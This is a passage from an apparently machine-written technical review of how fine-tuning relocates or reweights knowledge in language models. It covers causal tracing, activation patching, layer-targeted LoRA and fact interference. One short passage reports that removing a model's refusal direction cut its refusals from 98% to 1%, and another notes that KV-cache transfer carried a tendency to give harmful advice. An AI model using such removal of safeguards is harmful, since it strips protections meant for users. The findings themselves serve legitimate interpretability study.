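Zhang and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with versions trained for maths (MetaMath-7B), code (CodeLlama-7B) and commonsense questions. The lower layers had the largest shares in the base model, and the higher layers' shares were larger after fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that general world knowledge is stored mainly in lower layers and that fine-tuning moves task knowledge towards higher layers.

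However, percentage shares can change even when no facts have moved. Suppose restoring the lower layers has an effect of 0.3 in the base model and restoring the upper layers has an effect of 0.1, so the lower layers' share is 75%. If fine-tuning raises the upper layers' effect to 0.3 and leaves the lower layers' effect unchanged, the lower layers' share drops to 50%. The reported shift could therefore come from amplification in the upper layers, which is close to what Keng and Sun propose.

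It is also unclear how much of the traced effect reflects knowledge. A worked solution to a maths problem contains many ordinary words and numbers copied from the question. Adding noise to random tokens disrupts reading, copying and reasoning, and the trace does not separate them. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the type of corruption and the choice of measure can change which parts of a model appear important.

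Zhang and colleagues' training experiments are more convincing. They trained Llama 2 7B on maths problems while freezing all but a few layers. They then tested it on AddSub, a set of arithmetic word problems, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam they used to measure general knowledge.

| Layers trained | AddSub | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.29% | 43.95% |
| Lowest 2 | 3.29% | 40.37% |
| Lowest 6 | 11.14% | 41.71% |
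| Highest 2 | 13.42% | 43.85% |
| Highest 6 | 17.22% | 43.88% |

Training the highest layers taught the model more arithmetic and barely lowered its exam score. Some of the gain may come from learning to give answers in the expected form, since the base model got nearly everything wrong. Even so, the upper layers seem to be a good place to teach arithmetic.

But ordinary training doesn't necessarily change the best layers. The researchers found that weight changes under plain LoRA had little relation to the layers that causal tracing had picked out, and that some large changes were in the lower layers. This doesn't fit well with the claim that fine-tuning stores task knowledge in higher layers. It also suggests that training doesn't necessarily make its largest weight changes in the layers where restoring an activation helps most.

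Their proposed method, L2-LoRA, makes training favour the upper layers by adding a penalty to the loss:

L = L_task + η · Σ sₗ ‖ΔWₗ‖².

Here ΔWₗ is the LoRA update in layer l, η sets the overall strength of the penalty, and sₗ sets its strength in that layer. In principle, sₗ is the layer's share in a causal trace of general knowledge. To save computation, Zhang and colleagues instead use a fixed schedule in which the penalty is strongest in the lowest third of the layers, declines through the middle third and stays weak in the top third.

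With Llama 2 7B, L2-LoRA raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 60.6% under plain LoRA to 65.3%, close to the 66.5% of full fine-tuning. The evidence that it protects old knowledge is weaker. After training on commonsense questions, the older Llama 7B scored 28.3% on MMLU with L2-LoRA and 23.1% with plain LoRA, compared with 29.8% before training. Guessing would score 25%, so the model showed very little knowledge on MMLU even before training. After training on three tasks in a row, L2-LoRA had no meaningful advantage, scoring 23.6% against 23.3% for plain LoRA.

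### Familiar facts after general post-training

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether facts move during post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant. They compared Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with two later versions of each: one fine-tuned on example instructions and answers, and one that had completed every stage of post-training.

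The researchers used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The model saw four labelled examples and then had to label the last statement TRUE or FALSE. The researchers copied one activation at a time from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, and recorded how strongly the answer moved towards TRUE. They repeated this for every layer and token to map where the relevant information is. It had the most influence at the subject, the object and the last token.

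Maps of the pretrained Llama model and its later versions were almost identical, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. One set contained 55 pairs built from facts in the fine-tuning data, so the result also holds for facts that were included in post-training.

The correlations make the maps look more alike than they are. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero and rounded the rest to steps of 0.1. This left large parts of both maps blank, which raises the correlation. Individual values still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a general move from lower to upper layers would have been hard to miss, so this is good evidence that familiar facts mostly stay in place during post-training. It is weaker evidence about new facts, because the pretrained model probably already stored facts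 such as Paris being in France.

A fact can stay in the same place in a model while the way the model represents it changes. Du and colleagues found that activations from the pretrained model nearly always worked when copied into a later version, but copying in the other direction often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old way of representing a fact usable and adds new ones.

They also looked for a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones, by subtracting the average last-token activation for false statements at one layer from the average for true statements. A probe based on the pretrained model's direction classified statements in the fully post-trained Llama about as accurately as that model's own probe, with differences of less than 4 points on all six test sets. Adding the pretrained model's direction to the post-trained model's activations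 also flipped its TRUE and FALSE answers about as effectively as adding its own.

The direction linked to refusing harmful requests changed much more. Removing the post-trained model's own refusal direction cut its refusals from 98% to 1%, while removing the pretrained model's direction left them at 95%. So the same training can reorganise a model's behaviour while leaving its handling of familiar facts largely intact.

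*Moir* (2026) applied causal tracing to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo2-7B and Qwen3-8B. The most important layers were usually similar, but in Qwen3-8B the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording, so a six-layer difference between two models may be no larger than the difference between two phrasings of the same fact.

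### Maps of medical knowledge

In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) tried to map where five models process ages, symptoms, diseases, drugs and doses. They combined four methods: checking whether related terms form clusters in the activations, measuring how sensitive the answer is to each layer's weights, removing whole layers, and activation patching. Most of the evidence pointed to the first half of the network in Llama 3.3 70B, but to the second half in Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. If the maps are right, we can't assume that a rule about where one model stores medical facts holds for another.

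But the maps depend heavily on how the researchers drew them. For the clustering method, they marked the layers where clusters sharpened fastest, not the layers with the clearest clusters. In the 80-layer Llama model, the clusters were clearest at layer 63 for symptoms, 58 for diseases and 75 or later for drugs, all in the second half. The four methods also often picked different layers. Marinescu and colleagues suggest using the maps to choose which layers to fine-tune or edit, but the maps alone don't show that those layers are the best ones to change.

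One study tested a general model, Gemma3-27B, and its medical counterpart, MedGemma-27B. In both, symptoms clustered best at layer 12 and diseases at layer 61. For drugs grouped by medical specialty, the best layers were 44 and 45. However, the clustering scores were close to zero or negative, meaning that related terms hardly clustered at all, so the best layer isn't a reliable guide to where knowledge is stored. The similar layers are therefore not strong evidence that medical training moved nothing.

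Coarser measures also show few differences by depth. *MedProb* (2026) trained probes on each layer of models that handle both images and text. The medical version of Llama 3.2 11B had slightly higher probe accuracy than the general version through most of the network, but accuracy rose and fell with depth in much the same way in both. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) tested the hypothesis that medical models activate more of their MLP neurons on medical documents and found that they didn't. A fact could still move to another layer without affecting either measure.

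Bahador (2025), in *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on 9,958 research abstracts about epilepsy, then used activation patching to look for medical knowledge. Each clean prompt contained a question and its correct answer, and the corrupted version replaced that answer with a wrong one. Bahador concludes that the model stores definitions in one place and spreads associations over many layers.

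The published examples don't support this. In one of them, patching the first feed-forward layer raised the correct answer's lead from −0.34 to 0.43, compared with 0.76 in the clean run. Bahador calls this a 56% recovery, but the stated formula gives 70%. In another, the reported 13.6% is the share that patching failed to recover, so the recovery was about 86%. The perfect recovery for definitions came from patching the model's final output layer, which always gives the clean result, wherever the knowledge is stored. Bahador also didn't test GPT-2 before fine-tuning, so the study can't show whether facts moved to other layers.

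### Relocation or reweighting?

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Keng and Sun measured what each component adds directly to an answer. Zhang and colleagues measured the total effect of restoring a layer's activations, including everything that later layers do with them. Training that strengthened some upper components could increase the upper layers' share of the total effect while leaving the ranking of direct contributions largely unchanged, so both results could be true of the same model.

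The studies also tested different kinds of learning, from skills such as solving maths problems and writing code to facts such as the location of Paris. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison by training copies of Qwen2.5-7B on equal amounts of data. One copy learned to answer trivia questions, and the other learned to judge whether it could answer them. Training on answers changed the weights more in the shallow and middle layers, while training on judgement mainly changed the late layers. Spotting jargon is also a kind of judgement, which may help explain why UltraMedical's bias towards "jargon" showed up so clearly in layers 29 and 30.

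Work on general models also suggests that reasoning depends on higher layers. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), removing middle or deep layers sharply reduced accuracy on GSM8K. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared the same models answering quickly and reasoning at length, and found that activations stayed similar in the lower layers but diverged in the higher ones. So maths training may make the upper layers more important simply by strengthening a skill that already depended on them.

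The evidence doesn't support a strict division between facts in the lower layers and skills in the upper layers. Nief and colleagues could recover many newly learned facts about films using fine-tuned weights from the upper layers alone. Fu and colleagues measured the size of the weight changes, but the size of a change doesn't show whether it holds an answer. Besides teaching new answers, their trivia training may have made known ones easier to produce.

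The evidence suggests that specialised training reweights facts the base model already knew rather than moving them to other layers. Du and colleagues' maps are the best support for this, although they come from general post-training, not from training in medicine or law. Keng and Sun's results for medical definitions also support it. The upward shift that Zhang and colleagues found concerns skills and could itself be a form of reweighting. Facts may still move by a few layers, since none of these methods can locate a fact precisely enough to rule that out.

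A fact the base model never knew has no old location to move from, so researchers can't establish where training put it by comparing maps of the two models. They would first need to find questions that only the specialist model can answer, and then check which of its changed components enable it to answer them.

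## Transplants of activations: which components carry the specialist's gain

Cross-model activation patching copies a component's activation from the specialist's run into the base model's run on the same prompt. Because only the weights differ between the two runs, any difference between the activations comes from training. If the base model then does better, the copied activation carried something that training had added. But unlike a weight graft, the patch also brings in the effects of every changed weight upstream.

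### A stronger circuit or a rewired one

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to explain why training Llama-7B on arithmetic also made it better at tracking which object is in which box. The prompt lists the object in each of seven boxes, and the model has to complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". The base model was right 66% of the time. Two versions trained on arithmetic, one with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning, were both right 82% of the time.

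The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads that did the task as well as the whole base model. They then tested the same 72 heads in the arithmetic models, replacing the output of every other head with its average. Accuracy was 73% and 72%, higher than the full base model's, so the original circuit had improved at the task. The arithmetic models' own circuits had 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72.

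Some heads in the circuit find the position where the right object is mentioned and pass it on. The last group, the value fetchers, uses that position to find the object and copy it to the end of the prompt. When Prakash and colleagues copied only the value fetchers' outputs from an arithmetic model into the base model, the base model became as accurate as the arithmetic model. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also improved accuracy considerably. They conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) reached a similar view in *How Does Fine-Tuning Affect Your Model?*, which used synthetic tasks and found that fine-tuning usually added a thin "wrapper" to abilities the model already had.

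The patching result is weaker evidence about the value fetchers, which come last in the chain and so pass on any earlier improvements. The task also provides little evidence about stored facts, because the answer is always in the prompt.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, raised another objection, that the base model was already fairly good at the task, so they chose arithmetic problems that base models do badly. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, for example, LoRA raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy from 18.3% to 78.4%. They used EAP-IG to find circuits at a series of checkpoints, keeping the top 5% of edges. Edges entered and left the circuit at two to three times the rate that components did, mostly in the middle layers. They conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit mainly by changing the connections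 between existing components.

That ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because a component stays in the circuit as long as any one of its edges does. Edges would therefore change faster than components even if training reshuffled the edges at random. Prakash and colleagues compared sets of heads and what those heads do, so both accounts could be true of the same model.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuits to guide fine-tuning. Their method, CircuitLoRA, compares the circuits before and after fine-tuning, adds up the edge changes in each layer, and picks the five layers with the most change. It then runs LoRA again from the start, giving those layers a higher rank than the others. With rank 32 in the chosen layers and 8 elsewhere, accuracy on the sums reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when the five layers were chosen at random and 78.4% for plain LoRA, which trained slightly more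 weights. The gap was wider on number sequences (92.2%, against 81.7% and 83.4%), but only half a percentage point on multiplication and division.

So knowing which layers changed seems to help. However, CircuitLoRA needs an already fine-tuned model, which means training twice. On most of the tasks, it also used a higher learning rate in the chosen layers than plain LoRA did, which may account for some of the gain.

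### Lift, recovery and interference

Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, applied cross-model patching to models fine-tuned on question answering, including biomedical questions, and considered MLP blocks as well as attention heads. The analysis starts from a score ψ, which is the model's average loss on the reference answer with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. The lift is what the specialist gained:

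G = average of [ψ(specialist) − ψ(base)].

The recovery of a set of components S is how much of that gain returns when the base model runs with the specialist's activations in S:

Rec(S) = average of [ψ(base with S patched) − ψ(base)].

On MMLU, for instance, the loss was about 4.5 in the base model and 0.7 in the specialist, a drop of 3.8. Patching five components recovered 3.5 of that drop, or 93%.

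A patch might also change how the model handles other subjects. Off-domain interference measures this as the average size of the change in score on the other fields:

Int(S) = average of |ψ(base with S patched) − ψ(base)|.

Taking the absolute value means that improvements also count as interference, because the aim is to find components specific to one field. Asiaee calls the components that carry the lift "specialist mediators". An ideal set has high recovery, low interference and few components. In the language-model experiments, though, Asiaee ranked components by recovery alone and measured interference separately.

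If fine-tuning had changed only a few components, patching all of them would reproduce the specialist exactly, since every other component would receive the specialist's inputs and process them as the specialist does. Full fine-tuning changes every component a little, so patching a small set can recover the gain only approximately. Adding up the scores from patching each component alone can give the wrong value for the effect of patching them together.

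Suppose component u feeds v, v feeds z, and the score is the value of z. Each component passes on the value it receives, and u and v are both higher by 1 in the specialist.

- Patching u alone raises v by 1, which raises z by 1.
- Patching v alone also raises z by 1.
- Patching both raises z by 1, because the patch at v overwrites whatever u sends through it.

The single-component scores add up to 2, but the true recovery is 1. Asiaee therefore used such scores only to rank the candidates, and measured the recovery of each set by patching all its components at once.

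In the same example, training may have changed only u, yet v gets an equal score because it carries u's signal. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this kind of split when they compared base and instruction-tuned Llama models on following instructions, such as answering in capital letters. Copying activations picked out mainly attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights picked out mainly MLP neurons in the early layers, and the two sets overlapped little. Removing the top heads seriously damaged the ability to follow instructions, but restoring them alone brought back little of it. Sun and colleagues infer that the early neurons are the more likely source of the ability and that the heads gather and route what those neurons produce.

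### Five of 408 components

Asiaee's main experiments used Pythia-410M, which has 384 attention heads and 24 MLP blocks, 408 components in all. Full fine-tuning on 1,024 examples produced a separate specialist for each of GSM8K, MMLU and PubMedQA, with three training runs per field. Asiaee ranked the components on one set of 500 questions and measured recovery on another. The table shows the average share of the lift that each patch recovered.

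| Components patched | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 22% | 74% | 92% |
| Top 5 | 34% | 93% | 103% |
| Top 16 | 69% | 98% | 102% |
| All 384 attention heads | 74% | 94% | 103% |
| All 24 MLP blocks | −161% | 75% | 104% |
| All 408 | 100% | 100% | 101% |

Values above 100% mean that the patched base model scored slightly better than the specialist.

The ranking scored components in groups to save time, so it left out some of their effects on one another. Asiaee later repeated the scoring one component at a time. The top five components recovered 42% of the specialist's gain on GSM8K, 97% on MMLU and 98% on PubMedQA. In every run, three to five of these were MLP blocks.

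The lower rows of the table complicate this apparent support for the idea that MLP blocks store what a specialist learns. On PubMedQA, patching only the attention heads recovered the whole gain, and so did patching only the MLP blocks. Each apparently carries enough of the signal, so the top five components are one of several sufficient sets. On GSM8K, patching every MLP block made the base model much worse than it was without a patch. The base model was never trained to run with some of the specialist's activations, so the parts may not work together, and low recovery is therefore poor evidence that a component is unimportant.

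The gain was also concentrated in a few components in a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, fine-tuned once on PubMedQA. Five components, all MLP blocks, recovered 94% of the gain, or 88% with the more exact scoring.

Asiaee also tried ranking components by how much their activations had changed, which takes less compute than patching. In the 1.4B model, patching the top five components in this ranking gave a recovery of −71%, while patching five random components gave 4%. The ranking also did worse than random choice on GSM8K in the small model, though it came close to the patching scores on PubMedQA. A large change can lie in directions that have little effect on later layers, or it can disrupt a base model that hasn't changed along with it.

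To test how reliable the rankings are, Asiaee fine-tuned only three heads of a tiny transformer and checked whether each method could find them. Each method's score was the number of heads in both its chosen set and the fine-tuned set, divided by the number in at least one of them. When decoy heads had large activation changes but weak outputs, ranking by size of change scored 0.48. A greedy search, which adds the most helpful patch at each step, scored 0.80, and the simpler method used on the Pythia models scored 0.64. Without decoys, ranking by size of change scored perfectly, while the simpler method scored only 0.60 to 0.80. The simpler method can find a set of components that recovers the lift, but it doesn't reliably find the ones that training changed.

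### Facts or answer format

The specialists in these experiments had learned very little about their subjects. MMLU accuracy went from 22.7% to 23.9%, still no better than guessing. On PubMedQA it rose from 40.4% to 54.1%, but always giving the most common answer would score 54.0%. The specialist answered "yes" to 99.7% of the questions. About 93% of its training examples had the answer "yes", compared with 53–56% of the test questions.

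The end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the output, supplied 89% of the lift on MMLU and 60–63% on PubMedQA. In the 1.4B model it supplied 55%. The score covers both this token and the reference answer. On MMLU and PubMedQA the answer is normally a single token, so stopping makes up half of what the score measures. The base model tends to keep writing after its answer, while the specialist had learned to stop.

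The rest of the lift doesn't seem to come from knowledge either. A predictor that ignored the MMLU questions and gave each letter its overall frequency would have a loss of 1.38 on the answer token, lower than the specialist's 1.43. On PubMedQA, such a predictor would have a loss of 0.93. The specialist's was 2.70 because it was very confident in "yes" when the answer was something else. Asiaee accepts that the lift in these two fields reflects formatting, stopping and the mix of answers in the training data.

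GSM8K is the exception, since its worked solutions average 98 tokens and stopping accounts for only 6% of the gain. Its gain was also the most spread out, with five components recovering just 34% of it. Strong concentration may be typical of simple changes in format, but three fields are too few to establish a rule. Even on GSM8K, the specialist solved only 3.5% of the problems, up from 2.0%, but it learned to end 97% of its solutions with the answer marker from the training data, which the base model never used.

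Asiaee also ranked the components by how much they improved accuracy. On MMLU, this ranking was unrelated to the one based on loss, with correlations between −0.17 and 0.00. That is unsurprising when accuracy is at chance, but it means the five components can't be described as where the model stores its MMLU knowledge.

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) give another reason to expect patches to detect format first. As a transformer reads a prompt, it stores key and value vectors for each token, which attention uses when processing later tokens (the KV cache). The researchers fine-tuned three chat models with 4 to 8 billion weights on 12 tasks, then had each base model answer using the cache from its fine-tuned version. Habits such as always replying in German or in lower case mostly transferred, and attitudes such as a tendency to give harmful advice transferred to a large extent.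 Learned abilities, such as extracting records in a set format or parsing sentences, generally did not, although converting spelling to pronunciation transferred in part.

Much of the effect came from a few tokens identical in every training example, such as the markers between the user's turn and the model's. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning writes a kind of instruction into these positions that triggers behaviour the base model could already produce. They didn't test recall of new facts, but Nief and colleagues found that many new facts depend on fine-tuned weights at the last token, and a cache from earlier tokens can't supply those weights.

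A patching study of facts would need a different score. It could use only questions that the specialist answers correctly and the base model doesn't, and measure how much higher the right answer scores than a wrong one in the same format. If both answers are drug names of similar length, learning when to end an answer or to write in a certain style raises both scores about equally. Asiaee proposes part of this as a next step, a score that leaves out the end-of-sequence token.

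### Good patching sites and good training sites

Even if five components carry most of a specialist's gain, earlier work on knowledge editing gives some reason to doubt that training only those components next time would work best. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing doesn't indicate which layer to edit, and suggested that an edit in one layer can override information in another.

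Asiaee separates the two questions with a bound on the loss. Let R be a model's average loss in the field, and let an adapter be a small trainable update, such as a LoRA, near the chosen components. Then

R(adapter) ≤ R(specialist) + L(δ + ε).

Here δ is the average distance between the patched base model's outputs and the specialist's, and ε is the average distance between the adapter's outputs and the patched model's. L limits how fast the loss can change with the outputs, and it equals √2 for next-token prediction when the outputs are the raw token scores. The argument uses the triangle inequality, by which the average distance between the adapter's outputs and the specialist's is at most δ + ε.

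Choosing good patching sites makes δ small, but ε depends on what the adapter can compute. A patch at layer 12 inserts an activation that the specialist produced with changed weights in all the layers below. An adapter at layer 12 has to produce an equivalent activation from the base model's unchanged inputs, using a low-rank update that training has to find. The bound also works in only one direction, because an adapter that fails to imitate the patch can still reach a low loss in another way. Asiaee measured neither δ nor ε, so the bound explains how a good patching site can be a poor site for an adapter, but doesn't predict how large the difference will be.

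The experiment, run on Pythia-410M, compared LoRA adapters with the same number of trainable weights. Each method chose 6, 12 or 18 layers, at three ranks, and another version spread the same number of weights over all 24 layers. The table gives the average test loss, where lower is better.

| Layers trained | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by patching | 1.310 | 0.727 | 1.178 |
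| Random | 1.278 | 0.730 | 1.192 |
| Largest weight changes in full fine-tuning | 1.278 | 0.739 | 1.226 |
| All 24, at a lower rank | 1.227 | 0.727 | 1.296 |

Choosing layers by patching gave the worst result on GSM8K. On the other two fields it had the lowest average, but its advantage over random layers was smaller than the variation between training runs. Asiaee also tried adapters on just one to three layers for MMLU and PubMedQA. A good choice should matter more with so few layers, but patching again showed no clear advantage over random selection.

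This isn't quite a fair test of the patching scores. Asiaee chose the layers that contained the highest-ranked attention heads and ignored the MLP blocks, even though MLP blocks were prominent in the recovery results. Sets of 12 or 18 layers out of 24 also overlap heavily, whatever method is used to select them. On MMLU, every adapter closed nearly the whole gap to the specialist at its best setting, as one would expect if the adapters mainly had to learn when to stop.

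Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, found much the same in a larger model, Mistral-7B. They trained it on five tasks, including arithmetic, while trying to preserve its performance on general questions. One version trained only the 800 weight matrices in the base model's circuit for the task, and another trained 800 random ones. On arithmetic, both did better than training the whole model, but the circuit version did not do substantially better than the random one. Their explanation is that circuits move during training, so the base model's circuit leaves out matrices that the trained model will need. Using the circuit from an already fine-tuned copy instead clearly helped.

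That fits CircuitLoRA, which also relies on a circuit from after fine-tuning. But access to the fine-tuned model can't be the whole explanation, because Asiaee's ranking also used the finished specialist. CircuitLoRA looked for layers whose connections had changed, while Asiaee looked for components that carried the gain, and changed connections may be a better guide to where training needs more capacity. The arithmetic tasks also involved large gains in accuracy, so a good choice of layers could make more difference.

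Chen and colleagues found that attention circuits moved much more than MLP circuits, and they argue that maps made in advance should therefore work better for factual knowledge. They tested this by making a model forget hazardous biology. The model got 73.6% of the biology questions wrong after they updated the mapped matrices, compared with 71.6% after they updated random ones, and it kept slightly more of its general accuracy (45.7% against 44.1%). Both differences favour the mapped matrices, but they are too small to show that a map of the base model is a reliable guide to where to change facts.

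## Experiments on old facts: what learning new ones damages

A language model stores new facts in the same network as old ones, so a medical model that learns a thousand new drug interactions may start to give wrong answers about drugs it used to get right. Researchers often call such errors hallucinations. The word covers false statements whatever their cause, but here it mostly means a wrong answer to a question the model could answer before the new training.

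Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, linked these errors to unfamiliar facts in fine-tuning data. They first sorted questions by how well the base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, could already answer them. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, and for each set recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. A fact was "highly known" if the most likely answer was always right and "unknown" if every answer, including the samples, was wrong. Facts in between were "maybe known" or "weakly known".

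They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions that were equal in size but had different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped after 5 to 10 epochs, at the model's best score on separate questions, it had learned few of them, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 epochs it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped. A simple formula fitted the results well:

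accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of examples that are known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that are unknown and learned).

If half the training examples are unknown, learning all of the unknown ones lowers test accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The damage was much larger in a model that trained only on unknown facts. It got 95.6% of highly known test questions right at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 epochs. A model that trained equally long on highly known facts still got 98.4%, so long training alone doesn't explain the loss.

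### A control without new facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with open models and a cleaner design. They used three sets of facts, all about four relations, such as which country a place is in or what language a work is written in:

- 8,000 highly known facts in the training set, which teach the model the question format but nothing new
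- 8,000 unknown facts in the training set
- a held-out set of highly known facts that never appear in training, which shows what happens to old knowledge

In the first epoch or two, Qwen 2.5-1.5B learned the format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. That accuracy then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. In the control run, which left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed high and ended at 95.8%. Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, ending 11 to 12 points below their controls.

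This is strong evidence that learning the new facts caused the loss. But the control was harmless only for facts the model knew well. On weakly known facts, which the base model got right about 15–17% of the time, the control run cut accuracy to 4–5%, while ordinary training on the full mixture left it at about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easy facts makes it harder for the model to recall obscure ones. A general model probably holds many specialist facts in this weak form, so training it on familiar questions may still damage them.

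Learning new facts reduced accuracy most on "maybe known" facts, from about 64% to 43%. In all these tests, a wrong answer shows that the model no longer outputs the fact, but it does not show that training has erased the fact from the weights.

### Similar names and interference

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. Fine-tuning on unknown facts might teach the model to guess, because it rewards answers that the model has no basis for. The new facts might use up limited storage. Or they might interfere with old facts that the model represents in a similar way.

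To separate these possible causes, they taught the model the countries of invented places and varied only the names. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every new fact in both conditions. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after the model learned a million places with recombined names, but by no more than 4 after it learned a million with random identifiers. Guessing and limited storage should do similar harm in both conditions, so neither can be the main cause here.

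The researchers also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with random ones. Before training, they measured how close in direction the model's vectors for each kind of name were to its vectors for real cities. They then taught it 10,000 facts about names of each kind.

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on real places |
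|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Their explanation treats the model's store of facts as a single matrix W. Each subject has a vector k, its key, and each answer has a vector u. The matrix adds up the pairings of answers with keys, and the score of answer y for subject x is u_y · W k_x. One training step on a new subject j with answer a changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by

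η × [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × [k_j · k_h],

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects' keys. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, by an amount that depends on how similar the model's vectors for Bergadena and Milan are. In the full derivation, an old fact becomes more likely to fail as the sum of its squared overlaps with all the new subjects grows. It becomes less likely to fail the further its answer was ahead of the alternatives, which fits the heavier losses among "maybe known" facts.

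The theory gets the order of the four kinds of name right, but it does less well when the number of facts also changes. With a similarity of 0.45, a million identifiers have a summed squared overlap of at least 200,000. The sum for ten thousand name-like places can't exceed 10,000, yet they did more than twice the damage. Kaplan and colleagues call the theory qualitative, and raw similarity probably overstates how much an identifier shares with a city in the directions that matter for recall. A model can also easily tell anything that begins with "Loc_" apart from a city. Interference between similar subjects therefore looks like the right explanation for this experiment, but the formula can't yet predict how much damage a given training set will do.

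If this result carries over to specialist training, teaching a model about new drugs could damage what it has stored about old ones. New drugs have names, classes and uses much like those of old drugs, so a medical corpus is closer to the Bergadena case than to the random identifiers.

### Two remedies and their costs

Kaplan and colleagues' main remedy is self-distillation. They train the model for one epoch on known facts only, so that it learns the format, and save a frozen copy as a "teacher". Training then continues on the full mixture with an extra term in the loss:

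L = L_task + λ · D(teacher, model).

D measures how far the model's probabilities for each next token have moved from the teacher's on the same training examples. The method needs no sample of the original pretraining data, but the teacher must also process every batch.

If the model doesn't need to learn new facts, a simpler remedy is to freeze the MLP blocks and train only the attention weights. The table compares both remedies with more conventional ways of limiting weight changes, all tested on Qwen 2.5-1.5B.

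| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| MLP weights only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Penalty for moving away from earlier weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention weights only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Self-distillation reduced the loss of old facts to about 2 points and lowered the score on new ones by just over 1 point. Raising λ protected old facts further but slowed the learning of new ones considerably. The method also worked when it constrained only the 76 tokens to which the teacher gave the highest probability at each position, but not when it constrained 76 random ones. Self-distillation seems to work by keeping the plausible alternatives in their old order.

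Training only the attention weights protects old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. Kaplan and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how well this works. They report that training all the attention weights protected old facts well in the 1.5-billion-weight model, but when discussing the larger models, they write that this isn't enough and that only one type of attention matrix should change.

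They also tried both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers. Held-out factual accuracy ended at 79.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. Attention-only training also made the model a slightly worse assistant, as another model chose its answers 47.2% of the time, compared with 50.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. However, factual accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning had reached 86.9% after the third epoch, higher than with either remedy at any point, before declining. With 229 test questions, those best scores differ by only a few answers. Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that for data like this, stopping earlier might protect old facts just as well.

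### When every example of one kind is new

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a kind of damage that interference between similar names doesn't easily explain. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, field of study and university, and used continued pretraining to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of them. They then used half of those 2,000 as known facts in fine-tuning and kept the other half for testing. The remaining 1,000 people first appeared in fine-tuning, as unknown facts.

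The researchers trained the baseline model on questions about known people. In each variant, they replaced the questions about one attribute, such as birth year, with questions about unknown people. Accuracy on that attribute for the test people fell from an average of 54% to 25%. Accuracy on the other attributes fell only slightly. Accuracy on real questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts, fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%.

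The researchers then varied the share of training questions about unknown people. When the other questions about an attribute concerned known people, accuracy declined gradually at first. When the researchers removed those other questions, accuracy on the attribute collapsed, even if only a few questions about unknown people remained. A small number of new facts can't cause much interference, so it seems more likely that the model learned not to retrieve stored facts for that kind of question, because no training example rewarded it for doing so.

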